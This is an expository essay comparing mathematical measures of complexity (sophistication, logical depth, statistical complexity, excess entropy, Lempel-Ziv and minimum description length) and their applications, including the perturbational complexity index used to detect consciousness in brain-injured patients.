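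Gell-Mann himself wrote in Edge's *Plectics*, an essay on the study of simplicity and complexity, that a thing's complexity depends on "who or what is doing the describing" as well as on the thing. Céspedes and Fuentes accept McAllister's point about uniqueness, but argue that a properly defined context could fix a single value. On their view, effective complexity carries information about the context of the investigation as well as about the object. This is a reasonable defence of effective complexity as a tool for a particular investigation, but it gives up the idea that the number is a property of the object alone.

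### Strings that are all structure

All the strings so far have low sophistication, so does any string have high sophistication? Flipping coins almost certainly won't produce one. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, point out that a simple distribution is almost certainly a good model for a string drawn at random from it. The chance that the string falls more than *c* bits short of being typical of that distribution is at most 2⁻ᶜ.

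Still, such strings exist, and Antunes and colleagues use roughly this construction. It starts with a list of all strings of length *n* and runs every program shorter than *k* bits, where *k* is smaller than *n*. Whenever a program prints a finite set and stops, the construction crosses off the set's members if the set gives them a two-part description noticeably shorter than *n* bits. A short program can cross off many strings and a longer one only a few, but together they never cross off every string. Let *x* be the first string left.

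Knowing how many of the programs stop is enough to find *x*, because nothing more is crossed off once that many have stopped. That number takes about *k* bits to write down, so the algorithmic complexity of *x* is about *k*. But by construction, no model shorter than *k* bits gives a description of *x* much shorter than *n*. As long as the significance level is below *n* − *k*, the simplest model that counts is therefore about as long as the shortest program for *x*, which means that practically all the information in *x* is structure.

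Nobody could carry this out, because nobody knows how many of the programs stop. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which looks for measures suited to observers with limited computing power, notes that one can't show that any specific string has high sophistication. Since sophistication never exceeds algorithmic complexity by more than *c*, a proof that it is high would also prove that the string has no short program. Such proofs are impossible beyond a certain program length.

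### The link with logical depth

Ay and colleagues proved that strings like these must also be extraordinarily deep. If the effective complexity of *x* exceeds a small threshold, its logical depth exceeds f(C(x)), where *f* can be any simple increasing function that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows. One of their examples is a tower of powers, *n* raised to the *n* and so on, *n* levels high. The threshold is roughly the number of bits needed to write down C(x), so it is about 20 bits for a typical string of a million bits. The theorem also has a technical condition, which most strings meet.

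The proof is by contrapositive. Suppose that *x* has a nearly shortest program that stops within f(C(x)) steps. Consider the set of all strings that have programs no longer than that one and no slower than that limit. The whole set can be computed from the length and the function *f*, so it has a very short description. Specifying the position of *x* in the set takes no more bits than its program did. The set is therefore a good, simple model of *x*, and the effective complexity of *x* is low. Below the threshold, depth can take many values, including the lowest possible one, which random strings have. Ay and colleagues compare the jump at the threshold to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

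Antunes and colleagues turned this one-way result into a near-equality. Sophistication is measured in bits and logical depth in steps, so to compare them they used the Busy Beaver function, B(*n*), which is the longest running time of any program of at most *n* bits that eventually stops.

B(*n*) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. If a computable function stayed above it, we could tell whether any program stops by running it for the number of steps the function gives, because a program still running after that would never stop. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

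The conversion uses the inverse of this function. For a running time of *N* steps, bb(*N*) is the length of the shortest program that runs for at least *N* steps and then stops. The rescaled depth of *x* is bb(depth_c(x)), written depth^bb_c(x). The theorem holds that for some fixed number *e* and every sufficiently long string *x*,

depth^bb_{c+m}(x) ≤ soph_c(x) + m

soph_{c+m}(x) ≤ depth^bb_c(x) + m

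where m = e log₂|x|. So the two measures agree if one allows a margin of *m* bits in the result and another *m* bits in the significance level.

The proof that low sophistication implies low rescaled depth uses the condition that the model must stop on every input:

1. Take the best two-part description of *x*, with a program *p* and data *d*.
2. Try *p* on every possible input of the same length as *d*, and note the longest running time. Since *p* always stops, this search ends.
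3. The search needs only *p* and the length of *d*, so a program barely longer than *p* can carry it out and then run for at least that long.
4. The two-part description produces *x* within that time. So the rescaled depth of *x* is at most slightly more than the length of *p*.

For the other direction, suppose that *x* has a nearly shortest program of *k* bits, and that this program halts no later than the slowest halting program of *l* bits.

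1. Run all programs of *k* bits and all programs of *l* bits side by side. List the outputs of the *k*-bit programs in order of running time, and put a marker in the list each time an *l*-bit program stops.
2. There are at most 2ˡ markers, and *x* appears before the last one.
3. Take the segment between two markers that contains *x* as the model. To identify it, one only needs to know how many markers come before it, which takes about *l* bits.
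4. If the segment contains 2ˢ strings, the position of *x* in it takes *s* bits. At most 2ᵏ⁻ˢ segments can be that large, so about *k* − *s* bits are enough to say which of them it is. The whole description then comes to about *k* bits, nearly the shortest possible.

So *x* has a good model of about *l* bits. Ay and colleagues had already shown that effective complexity without extra constraints is close to the set-based version of sophistication. Sophistication (a measure of planning), effective complexity (a measure from physics) and rescaled depth (a measure of computing time) therefore all give nearly the same curve.

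### How much the agreement is worth

Semenov and colleagues explain that running times normally depend on the machine, and that theorems about them tend to run into open questions such as whether P equals NP. The Busy Beaver scale is so coarse that the differences between machines no longer matter.

Most differences between objects also have little effect on rescaled depth. A program that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and then stops needs at most a few hundred bits on any reasonably simple machine, and so does one that counts to 10 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰. Calculating pi by polygons instead of a modern algorithm makes practically no difference on this scale. Suppose that the laws of physics are short to state and that simulating the history of life on Earth would take as many as 10 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Then, by Bennett's slow growth law, the human genome's rescaled depth is almost certainly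 no more than the length of the laws plus a few hundred bits and a margin, while the genome itself takes six billion bits to write out. Its sophistication is similarly low, because the model would be the laws of physics with their starting conditions, and everything else in the genome would count as accident.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes a similar point about two fluids mixing. They form extremely intricate patterns, but with unlimited computing power and suitable random starting data, one could reproduce those patterns exactly from simple laws. So the measures agree about strings that no physical process is likely to produce, and nearly everything else counts as simple under all of them. Bennett wanted a measure that would distinguish a living thing from a gas, but these measures give the two almost the same value.

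Gell-Mann and Lloyd may have anticipated this, because they suggested limiting the time a program can take to compute *P*. A strict enough limit would rule out a model that must simulate the history of life, and a genome's regularities could then require a long description. But the theorem uses a version of effective complexity without a time limit.

The agreement also doesn't help anyone calculate a value for a particular object, because sophistication, logical depth and the conversion between them are all uncomputable. According to *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, even approximating sophistication means simultaneously solving the linked problems of finding the best model and finding the best way to specify the object given that model. Vereshchagin and Shen describe a big gap between this theory and machine learning, which also looks for good models of data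 but often works without a theoretical explanation.

The theorem also holds only to within a logarithmic margin, which can be as large as the sophistication itself. For a billion-bit string, log₂|x| is about 30, which is tiny if the string's sophistication is in the hundreds of millions. But the list recording which programs shorter than *n* bits stop has 2ⁿ − 1 entries and a sophistication of only about *n*. The logarithm of its length is also about *n*, so the theorem is no use for this list, which is the standard example of a deep string.

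Antunes and colleagues also proved that no constant shift in the significance level works for every string. For any large enough significance level *l*, there are arbitrarily long strings whose rescaled depth at that level is nearly their full length, while their sophistication at level zero stays below a limit that depends only on *l*. Closing that gap requires a shift of more than *l* bits, and *l* can be as large as one likes.

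A small shift of this kind can greatly change a string's sophistication. Take the construction from before with *n* = 1,000,000 and *k* = 999,000. The shortest program for the resulting string has about 999,000 bits, and a program that copies the string out is about 1,000 bits longer. A significance level of 900 rules out the copying program, and the sophistication is about 999,000 bits, which means nearly all of the string's information counts as structure. A level of 1,100 allows it, so "all strings of a million bits" becomes an acceptable model and the sophistication drops to about 20 bits.

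Antunes and colleagues proved a stronger version, in which the shift does not depend on the string's length. For every large *c*, there are infinitely many strings whose sophistication falls by at least three quarters of their length when the significance level rises from *c* to *c* + *e* log *c*, where *e* is a fixed number. They add that any fraction below one can replace three quarters. For these strings, the fragility that Bennett's significance level was meant to remove reappears at a different significance level.

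Antunes and Fortnow had suspected something like this and proposed "coarse sophistication", which adds *c* to the result as a penalty instead of fixing it. This gives one number per string, but someone has to choose the penalty's weight, and a slight change in that weight can also change the result drastically. It is probably better to report the whole curve instead of a single number, as Kolmogorov did from the start. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that these curves can take essentially any shape the definition allows, so no single significance level suits all strings.

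Another doubt is that the model of *x* may carry information about the halting problem, when one would expect it to be a denoised version of *x*, like a sharp copy of a grainy photograph. The proof above identified the segment containing *x* by a count of how many programs had stopped. More generally, for any string, one can compute a nearly simplest good model from the opening digits of a number that records how many programs of a certain length stop. Two unrelated strings with the same algorithmic complexity and the same sophistication can therefore have models that carry practically the same information. It's hard to see how information about the halting problem could be what a genome and a novel have in common.

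As a repair, Vereshchagin proposed accepting a model only if a short program that stops on every input can compute it from *x*. This makes the models more meaningful by tying them more closely to the string. But Vereshchagin also showed that sophistication defined this way can be far larger than ordinary sophistication, and that some random experiments have a non-negligible probability of producing strings with a large amount of it. The new definition therefore no longer agrees with depth.

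People also rarely describe anything from scratch. A biologist describing a new species takes for granted what is known about its relatives. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, asked whether the two measures still agree when the computer is given another string whose length isn't counted, and found that they can disagree. The counterexample uses strings of the kind constructed above. Alexey Milovanov discovered that if such a string has *n* bits and an algorithmic complexity of *k*, any *k* of its bits are enough to recover the rest with only a little extra information.

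For example, one with a million bits and a complexity of 800,000 can be cut into a piece *x* of 600,000 bits and a piece *y* of 400,000. Given *x*, a program needs only about 200,000 bits to recover *y*, and the sophistication of *y* given *x* is also about 200,000. But that program runs for about as long as the slowest program of 800,000 bits that stops, so the rescaled depth of *y* given *x* is about 800,000. The piece *x* contains information about which programs stop, which lets a short program run for much longer than it could alone.

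This is less damaging than the instability, because Bédard also found where the difference comes from. The Busy Beaver function used here covers programs that can't read *x*. With the version for programs that can, the two measures agree again.

Bédard also showed that, on the Busy Beaver scale, the depth of a pair of objects *x* and *y* is about equal to the depth of *x* or the depth of *y* given *x*, whichever is greater. This fits Bennett's flask, which seems hardly more complex when full of bacteria than with only one. Sophistication follows the same rule only after a correction for the information *x* contains about which programs halt.

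## Measures of the memory that prediction needs, and how the families disagree

Algorithmic complexity, logical depth and sophistication apply to one string at a time, and no program can calculate any of them for every string. In 1986 Peter Grassberger proposed a measure for processes, which are sources that emit symbols with certain probabilities, such as a repeatedly flipped coin. His measure is the smallest amount of information about the past that a predictor must store to predict the future as well as the whole past allows.

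Shalizi explains why this measure is attractive in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*. Past tosses of a coin don't help predict the next one, so there is nothing to store. If a sequence repeats every *p* symbols, the predictor only needs to store the current position in the cycle, which takes log₂ *p* bits. So coins and short cycles both score low, while other processes can score high. Grassberger didn't say how to find the best predictor, but James Crutchfield and Karl Young provided a method in 1989.

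### Causal states

The method has four steps:

1. List every possible past, meaning every sequence of symbols that could have led up to the present.
2. For each past, work out the probability of every possible future.
3. Put two pasts in the same group if they give the same probabilities for all futures. Each group is a causal state.
4. Work out how often the process is in each state, and take the Shannon entropy of those frequencies.

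The result is the statistical complexity, written

C_μ = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

where P(*s*) is the probability of being in causal state *s*. A process goes in and a number of bits comes out. The word "causal" promises more than the method delivers, because the states only fix the probabilities of what comes next.

A fair coin has one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero. A source that alternates between 0 and 1 has two causal states, each occupied half the time, so its statistical complexity is one bit. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2003) defines the golden mean process as a source that emits 0 and 1 with equal chances, except that a 1 always follows a 0. It is named for the number of sequences it allows, which grows by a factor close to the golden ratio with each extra symbol.

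Here all pasts ending in 1 give one forecast and all pasts ending in 0 give another, so there are again two causal states. Half the visits to the "after 1" state lead to the "after 0" state, and every visit to "after 0" leads back to "after 1", so the process spends two thirds of its time in "after 1" and one third in "after 0". The entropy of those frequencies is log₂ 3 − 2/3, or about 0.918 bits. Only "after 1" involves a random choice, which adds one bit two thirds of the time, so the entropy rate, the average number of new random bits per symbol, is 2/3.

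The even process emits 1s only in runs of even length. After a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. Halfway through a pair, it always emits another 1. The two causal states have the same frequencies as before, so the statistical complexity is again 0.918 bits and the entropy rate 2/3. But the last symbol no longer identifies the state, which depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to determine this, because they might all be 1s.

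An observer who starts watching the even process in the middle of a run can't tell which state it is in until the first 0 arrives. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), which applies causal states to one-dimensional models of magnets, represents this stage with extra "transient" states. More complicated processes can have infinitely many causal states, and according to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), these can form a fractal or a continuum.

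### The uniqueness theorem

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states predict as well as the entire past, that no equally good predictor uses less memory, and that any predictor which ties with them is the same one under different labels. They compared causal states with every other way of sorting pasts into groups. The argument goes roughly as follows:

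1. Suppose a rival grouping predicts as well as the whole past. If one of its groups mixed pasts with different forecasts, the forecast for that group would have to be an average of them. Averaging different forecasts adds uncertainty, so the grouping would predict worse than the whole past. No rival group can therefore mix causal states.
2. So each rival group lies inside a single causal state, and knowing the group is enough to know the state. The entropy of the rival groups can't be lower than that of the causal states.
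3. If the two entropies are equal, then knowing the causal state is also enough to know the rival group. The two groupings are the same, except perhaps for pasts that have zero probability.

Many other complexity measures lack this kind of result. The result is also why causal states could replace the arbitrary list of states in thermodynamic depth.

Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledge, however, that their causal states are the smallest only for predicting futures of every length, which is the hardest version of the task. Predicting just the next symbol can take less memory. Suppose a source prints symbols in pairs. It flips a fair coin and prints the outcome. If that was a 0, it prints another 0, and if it was a 1, it flips again and prints the new outcome. Then it starts over. The source has three causal states (about to start a pair, just printed a first 0, just printed a first 1), occupied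 one half, one quarter and one quarter of the time, so its statistical complexity is 1.5 bits. Somebody who only wants to predict the next symbol can merge "about to start a pair" with "just printed a first 1", since a fair flip follows both, and needs only 0.81 bits.

Reading the same source's output backwards gives a different statistical complexity. The second symbol of each pair then comes first, and it is a 0 three quarters of the time. The three states now have probabilities of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, which gives about 1.41 bits. The entropy rate is the same in both directions. A process can therefore have two statistical complexities, and Shalizi and Crutchfield reasonably treat a difference between them as a basic property of the process.

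The theorem also assumes that one knows the exact probability of every block of symbols and that these probabilities don't change over time. Real data only allow estimates. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, class statistical complexity with logical depth and effective complexity as thought experiments that nobody can use in practice. Shalizi stresses that people can calculate statistical complexity and have done so for real data, such as fluctuations in the Earth's magnetic field. That seems enough to refute the strong claim that nobody can use it in practice, but Shalizi and Crutchfield admitted in 2001 that nobody yet had a full theory of how large the errors in such estimates are.

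### What the past shares with the future

Grassberger also defined a second quantity, which researchers now usually call excess entropy. It is the amount of information that the past shares with the future:

E = I[past; future]

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the four processes, the values in bits are:

| Process | Entropy rate | Statistical complexity | Excess entropy |
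|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Golden mean | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Even | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

In the golden mean process, the last symbol gives all the information from the past that helps predict the future. Once the next symbol is known, the last one adds nothing about the symbols after it. The excess entropy is therefore the information that two neighbouring symbols share. One third of all symbols are 0s, so the next symbol has an entropy of 0.918 bits if no earlier symbols are known, and an average of 0.667 bits if the last symbol is known. The excess entropy is the difference, 0.252 bits.

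In the even process, the future reveals the present state completely. If an even number of 1s comes before the next 0, the process was at the start of a pair or about to emit a 0, and if the number is odd, it was halfway through a pair. So all 0.918 bits of memory eventually show up in the output. The values in the table match the exact expressions in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009), which are log₂ 3 − 4/3 for the golden mean process and log₂ 3 − 2/3 for the even process.

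Statistical complexity exceeds excess entropy by the amount of memory that a predictor needs but that cannot be inferred from the process's future output. Mahoney and colleagues call this difference crypticity. When the golden mean process emits a 1, it is equally likely to have been in either of its two states beforehand. This happens two thirds of the time and leaves one bit unknown, so the crypticity is 0.667 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that excess entropy cannot exceed statistical complexity, and they warn against treating excess entropy as the amount of information a process stores.

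Another way to calculate excess entropy shows how the two processes differ. An observer who sees only short blocks of symbols misses some of the regularities and so overestimates the entropy rate. Excess entropy is the sum of these overestimates over all block lengths. For the golden mean process, the overestimate is 0.252 bits with single symbols and zero with longer blocks. For the even process, it is 0.252 bits with single symbols, 0.208 with pairs and 0.126 with triples, and it never quite reaches zero.

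The two measures can also rank processes in opposite orders. Suppose the even process, whenever it has a choice, emits a 0 nine times out of ten instead of half the time. Its statistical complexity and excess entropy both become about 0.44 bits. It is now simpler than the golden mean process by statistical complexity (0.44 against 0.92) but more complex by excess entropy (0.44 against 0.25). Because both measures take exactly the same input here, the disagreement does not come from comparing different things.

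This disagreement is at least well understood, because crypticity accounts for all of it. Different researchers have also arrived at the same measure, excess entropy. Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008), in *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, list five other names for it, including "stored information", "effective measure complexity" and "predictive information", and Shalizi says that people have rediscovered it many times in many contexts. So some of the dozens of rival measures are one measure under several names, and counting names exaggerates how much the field disagrees.

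### Order times disorder

Many researchers have started from the idea that complexity must be zero for both perfect order and perfect disorder, with a peak somewhere in between. López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet (1995), in *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, take a perfect crystal and an ideal gas as their two simple extremes and propose the product

C = H × D, where D = Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)²

H is the Shannon entropy, which is zero for the crystal. D measures how far the probabilities of the system's N possible states are from equal, and is zero for the gas.

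Feldman and Crutchfield (1998), in *Measures of Statistical Complexity*, examined how this product changes as a system grows. For a coin with a 90% chance of landing heads, the product gives a complexity of 0.15 for one flip, 0.80 for five flips, and about a ten-millionth for a hundred. Feldman and Crutchfield argue that independent flips have no structure, so their complexity should be zero however many there are. They also proved that the product shrinks to zero as the system grows for a large class of processes that do have structure, including all one-dimensional models of magnets whose forces have finite strength and range.

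Other researchers had already looked for the system that scores highest. Among very large systems, it is one in which a single configuration has a probability of two thirds and all the others are equally likely. This is a strange model of complexity, because such a system is like a source that prints one fixed text two thirds of the time and noise the rest of the time.

The shrinking comes from D, so Feldman and Crutchfield replaced it with a measure of unevenness that grows with the system's size. For long binary sequences with an entropy rate of *h*, the repaired product is proportional to

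h(1 − h)

This no longer vanishes in large systems, but it contains no information beyond the entropy rate. The golden mean process, the even process and a coin that lands tails about 17 percent of the time all score 2/9 because they have the same entropy rate, even though the coin has no memory. Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi (2000), in *Comment on "Simple Measure of Complexity"*, made the same objection to any measure that depends only on disorder, since it can't distinguish between structures that are equally disordered.

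The repaired product is also zero for anything with an entropy rate of zero, including every repeating sequence, however long its cycle. Feldman and Crutchfield reply that an entropy rate of zero means perfect predictability, not perfect order. A sequence with a period of 1,729 takes more memory to predict than a constant one, and excess entropy reflects this, at 10.8 bits for the first and zero for the second.

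These criticisms come from a small group who were developing rival measures, but most are mathematical and don't depend on who made them. The requirement that independent coin flips score zero is more of a choice, though few people would reject it.

### Complexity plotted against entropy

If complexity depended only on randomness, every system would lie on one curve in a plot of complexity against randomness. Some had hoped for such a universal curve because physicists had found that very different materials follow the same curves near the temperature at which they change phase. The idea that complexity peaks sharply at an "edge of chaos" between order and disorder was also popular.

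Wackerbauer and colleagues published a comparative classification of complexity measures in 1994. In their later survey, Feldman and colleagues instead used a single measure of structure, excess entropy, and plotted it against the entropy rate for many kinds of system.

Some of the systems follow simple equations. In the logistic map, a number *x* between 0 and 1 changes at each step to *rx*(1 − *x*), and an observer records whether it is above or below one half. Feldman and colleagues varied *r* from 3.4 to 4 in steps of 0.0001 and, wherever the output was random, sampled ten million blocks of symbols for each value. They found many different excess entropies at the same entropy rate. The highest values are at the perfectly predictable end, where the entropy rate is zero, rather than in the middle. Excess entropy has no upper limit there because the output's period doubles repeatedly as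 *r* increases towards the start of chaos, and each doubling adds one bit of excess entropy while the entropy rate stays at zero.

Models of magnets gave other shapes. The survey calculated exact values for a one-dimensional model at 100,000 random combinations of temperature, magnetic field and forces between neighbours. The points form what the authors call a "batcape", with its tips at the repeating patterns that the magnet settles into when cold. A two-dimensional magnet does have a peak in the middle, close to the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, so the familiar picture is right for some systems.

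Earlier studies had reported a sharp transition in complexity among cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all follow one simple rule, such as Rule 110. Feldman and colleagues drew 1,000 rules at random from about 4.3 billion and found no peak in complexity. They attribute the earlier result to measures that covered only single cells and neighbouring pairs, and to a way of choosing rules that favoured complex ones.

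They also tried to survey processes directly by listing the possible sets of causal states for binary sources. If every random choice is fair, there are 1,476 distinct machines with up to four states and 35,186 with five, and they calculated values for nearly all of them. Some are both very random and highly structured. One cycles through five steps and makes a random choice at three of them. Its entropy rate is 3/5, yet its excess entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the highest possible for five states.

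Feldman and colleagues conclude that no universal curve relates structure to randomness, and that the plots for different kinds of system don't look alike. This is good evidence that structure is not a function of randomness. It is weaker evidence about how common any combination of the two is, because the shape of a plot depends on how the systems are sampled. For example, the one-dimensional magnets are a subset of a class of random sources with a four-state memory, but a random sample of 100,000 sources from that class gave a very different plot. The survey also doesn't compare excess entropy with measures such as logical depth.

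### One string or a whole process

One can compare the families directly by applying them to the same strings, each about a billion symbols long. The last string records which of the roughly one billion programs shorter than 30 bits ever stop.

| String | Algorithmic complexity | Logical depth | Sophistication | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | Very low | Low | Very low | 0 |
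| Coin flips | About a billion bits | Low | Very low | 0 |
| Digits of pi | Very low | Higher | Very low | 0, going by block frequencies |
| Which programs stop | Very low | Enormous | Very low, but nearly all of its algorithmic complexity | Depends on the computer |

The statistical measures disagree most clearly with the others about pi, which *Some Thoughts on Complexity Measures* (Feldman, 2006) presents as a puzzle about randomness. Counting how often each block of binary digits occurs in pi gives an entropy rate of one bit per digit, the same as for a fair coin, although a short program prints every digit. Pi and the coin flips therefore score the same on a statistical measure, but by Bennett's measure pi takes far more work to produce.

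The measures disagree because logical depth is defined for a string and statistical complexity for a process. Finding the statistical complexity of pi therefore requires first deciding which process the digits came from. Counting blocks of digits amounts to choosing a fair coin, which has the same block frequencies. Someone who recognised the digits could predict them all, but would need more and more memory to keep track of the position in the expansion. A process that always produces the digits of pi in order also lacks the unchanging probabilities that the theorem about causal states requires.

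The list of programs has the same problem. On some computers, programs that begin with the same bits tend to behave alike, so the list will contain long runs and other statistical patterns that it may not contain on other computers. The encoding also matters, even for the other measures. We could replace the list with the number of programs on it that stop, which is enough to reconstruct the list. For programs shorter than *n* bits, this number takes about *n* bits to write down and is almost incompressible. If it had a much shorter description, a program shorter than *n* bits could use it to reconstruct the list, then find and print a string that no program that short can print. So when *n* is large, the number is shallow and looks like coin flips, while the list we can compute from it is extremely deep.

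The two families agree on how random a coin is, so their difference over coin flips is partly about whether to call that randomness complexity. Shalizi points out that if a process has unchanging probabilities, the average algorithmic complexity of its output, divided by the output's length, approaches the entropy rate. Algorithmic complexity therefore corresponds to the entropy rate, not to statistical complexity.

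Feldman also suggests that sophistication is roughly the algorithmic counterpart of excess entropy, but the analogy is loose. The 1,000 flips of a biased coin that contained 100 ones had a sophistication of about 20 bits, because the model has to include the length and the number of ones. The excess entropy of a biased coin is zero. The values differ because statistical measures take the probabilities as given and don't count the bits needed to describe them.

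That choice causes a conflict even when the difference between strings and processes as inputs doesn't matter. Suppose two sources each repeat a block of 1,000 bits forever. One block is 999 ones followed by a zero, and the other came from 1,000 coin flips. Both sources are deterministic once running, so a long enough stretch of output shows practically everything about the process. A predictor that already contains the block only needs to know the current position in it, so statistical complexity and excess entropy are each log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, for both sources. But algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, is almost certainly around 1,000 bits higher for a long stretch of output from the source with the random block.

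One might try to settle this by also counting the description of the predictor, much as Jorma Rissanen's stochastic complexity does. It adds the bits needed to specify a model to the bits needed to encode the data using that model. Shalizi thinks this has worked very well for choosing between models but not for measuring the complexity of a natural system. The total increases with the randomness of the data, and it depends on how the models are encoded. Someone could reduce the stochastic complexity of any particular data set to one bit by giving the right model a short enough code.

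Shalizi calls statistical complexity an objective property of the system, whereas Feldman expects any statement about complexity to be partly about the observer. The logistic map suggests that both are partly right, because its statistical complexity, like its thermodynamic depth, depends on the threshold. At *r* = 4, the readings have a statistical complexity of zero with a threshold of one half, but not with one of about 0.85. Once someone fixes the threshold, the number is as objective as Shalizi says, but the equation doesn't determine which threshold to use.

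## What complexity research achieved without an agreed definition

Choices like where to put the threshold are easier when someone needs the number for a particular purpose, because some thresholds serve that purpose better than others. Several complexity measures have proved useful for such purposes while researchers continued to disagree about what complexity is.

### Compressing files and choosing models

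In 1976 Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv proposed a computable measure of complexity for finite strings. Algorithmic complexity is uncomputable because it allows any program as a description. Lempel and Ziv allowed only descriptions that build the string from left to right, copying earlier parts wherever possible. The complexity is the number of pieces this takes. They soon turned the idea into compression methods, and ZIP files and PNG images still use versions of them.

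The 1978 version cuts a string into phrases, each the shortest that has not come up before. Every phrase is then an earlier phrase plus one new symbol, so the compressed file only has to identify the earlier phrase and the new symbol. A billion ones become 1, 11, 111 and so on, for about 45,000 phrases. At no more than 17 bits each, they fit in under 100 kilobytes, compared with 125 megabytes for the original. For a billion coin flips, the compressed file is slightly longer than the original.

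Ziv and Lempel proved that for a very wide class of sources with unchanging probabilities, the compressed length per symbol under their compression method approaches the entropy rate as the file grows. The method was so useful because it works without being given the probabilities in advance, which lets the same program compress English, Finnish and computer code.

People could develop data compression without agreeing that coin flips are complex. Random files need the most disk space, so it is useful for this purpose that algorithmic complexity ranks random strings highest, although that is the usual complaint about it. Compression is also easy to test, because a method works if the compressed file is smaller and the original can be recovered intact.

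Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, also from 1978, applies the same thinking to statistics. The question is how complicated a model the data can support. The principle picks the model that minimises Rissanen's stochastic complexity. In the notation of *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the minimum is

L(x) = min over H of [L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)]

where L(*H*) is the length of the model *H* in bits and the other term is the length of the data *x* when encoded with it. Suppose we have 1,000 symbols from the golden mean process, in which a 1 always follows a 0, and want to know how many past symbols a model should take into account. With *n* observations, it is worth stating each probability in the model to about ½ log₂ *n* bits, which is 5 bits here. In round numbers:

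| Symbols remembered | Probabilities to state | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 918 | 923 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 667 | 677 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 667 | 687 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 667 | 707 |

Remembering one symbol shortens the description of the data by 251 bits and lengthens the description of the model by 5. Remembering more lengthens the model further and saves only a bit or two on the data, by fitting chance patterns. So the principle picks the right model, and one can check the choice by predicting new symbols. Most of the 677 bits are randomness, but this doesn't matter because choosing a model only requires the differences between the totals.

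### Detecting consciousness

Some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes but show no purposeful behaviour, which doctors call a vegetative state. Others, in a minimally conscious state, make occasional purposeful responses. Doctors tell the two apart by watching what patients do, but they can get it wrong because a patient may be conscious but unable to move, hear, or understand instructions.

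Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced a test that requires nothing from the patient. They started from the theoretical idea that consciousness depends on brain activity that is both integrated, with different areas of the cortex affecting one another, and differentiated, with those areas doing different things. Their perturbational complexity index, or PCI, works roughly as follows:

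1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex while about 60 electrodes record the response. The operator repeats this around 150 times.
2. A computer estimates where in the cortex the activity came from. It then fills in a table with a 1 for each place and moment, over about 300 milliseconds, at which the pulse had a statistically significant effect, and a 0 everywhere else.
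3. A Lempel-Ziv algorithm compresses the table. The index is the resulting complexity, scaled so that a random table would score about one.

The table compresses well if the response stays near the coil, since most entries are then zero, or if the whole cortex responds in unison, since the entries then repeat. It is hard to compress only when the response spreads widely and differs from place to place.

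Lempel-Ziv complexity is highest for random data, which could give a noisy brain the highest score. The PCI procedure largely prevents this by removing most of the noise before compression. Activity unrelated to the pulse varies from one repetition to the next, so it mostly averages out and doesn't pass the significance test. PCI therefore doesn't need a new definition of complexity that gives noise a low score.

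The main validation came from Casarotto, Comanducci, Rosanova and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They first tested 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, including healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients. A single cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. They then applied it to 81 patients who could not communicate. It classed 36 of the 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious, a sensitivity of 94.7%, along with 9 of the 43 patients in a vegetative state.

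The researchers chose the cut-off to fit those same 150 people, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The result for minimally conscious patients is a fairer test, but with only 38 of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The results for the nine vegetative patients are harder to interpret because these patients can't tell anyone whether they are conscious. They might be conscious but unable to show it, or the index might be wrong about them.

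Later outcomes in such patients give some indirect evidence. In *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review of the technique, Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which the measurements showed consciousness returning before the patients' behaviour did. They put the cut-off for PCI at 0.31 and divide the vegetative patients in the 2016 study into 13 with no response to the pulse, 21 with a simple local response, and the 9 with a complex one. They place PCI between external and clinical validation, the last two of their four stages.

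The test is still difficult to carry out. It requires brain scans to guide the coil, a lot of computation, and a patient who stays awake, since drowsiness can lower a healthy person's score. It also averages over several minutes, so it can miss brief changes in consciousness. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* describes a first attempt to use it on a critically ill patient soon after a brain injury. A larger trial began in November 2024 and is due to enrol 120 participants. According to BiotechHunter's *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*, the trial will compare PCI with the best evidence from repeated examinations, brain imaging and electrical recordings, with the main results due in 2029.

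Researchers have also replaced the original complexity measure with others. One variant, PCI-ST, counts transitions between states in the brain's response, and needs fewer electrodes and much less computation. Ziemann and colleagues report that its sensitivity is 91.9%. *Beside Resting-State EEG in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Patients* uses permutation entropy, which is based on the order of high and low values in a recording and requires no magnetic pulse. Vegetative patients who later improved had started with higher permutation entropy over the parietal lobe, towards the back of the head.

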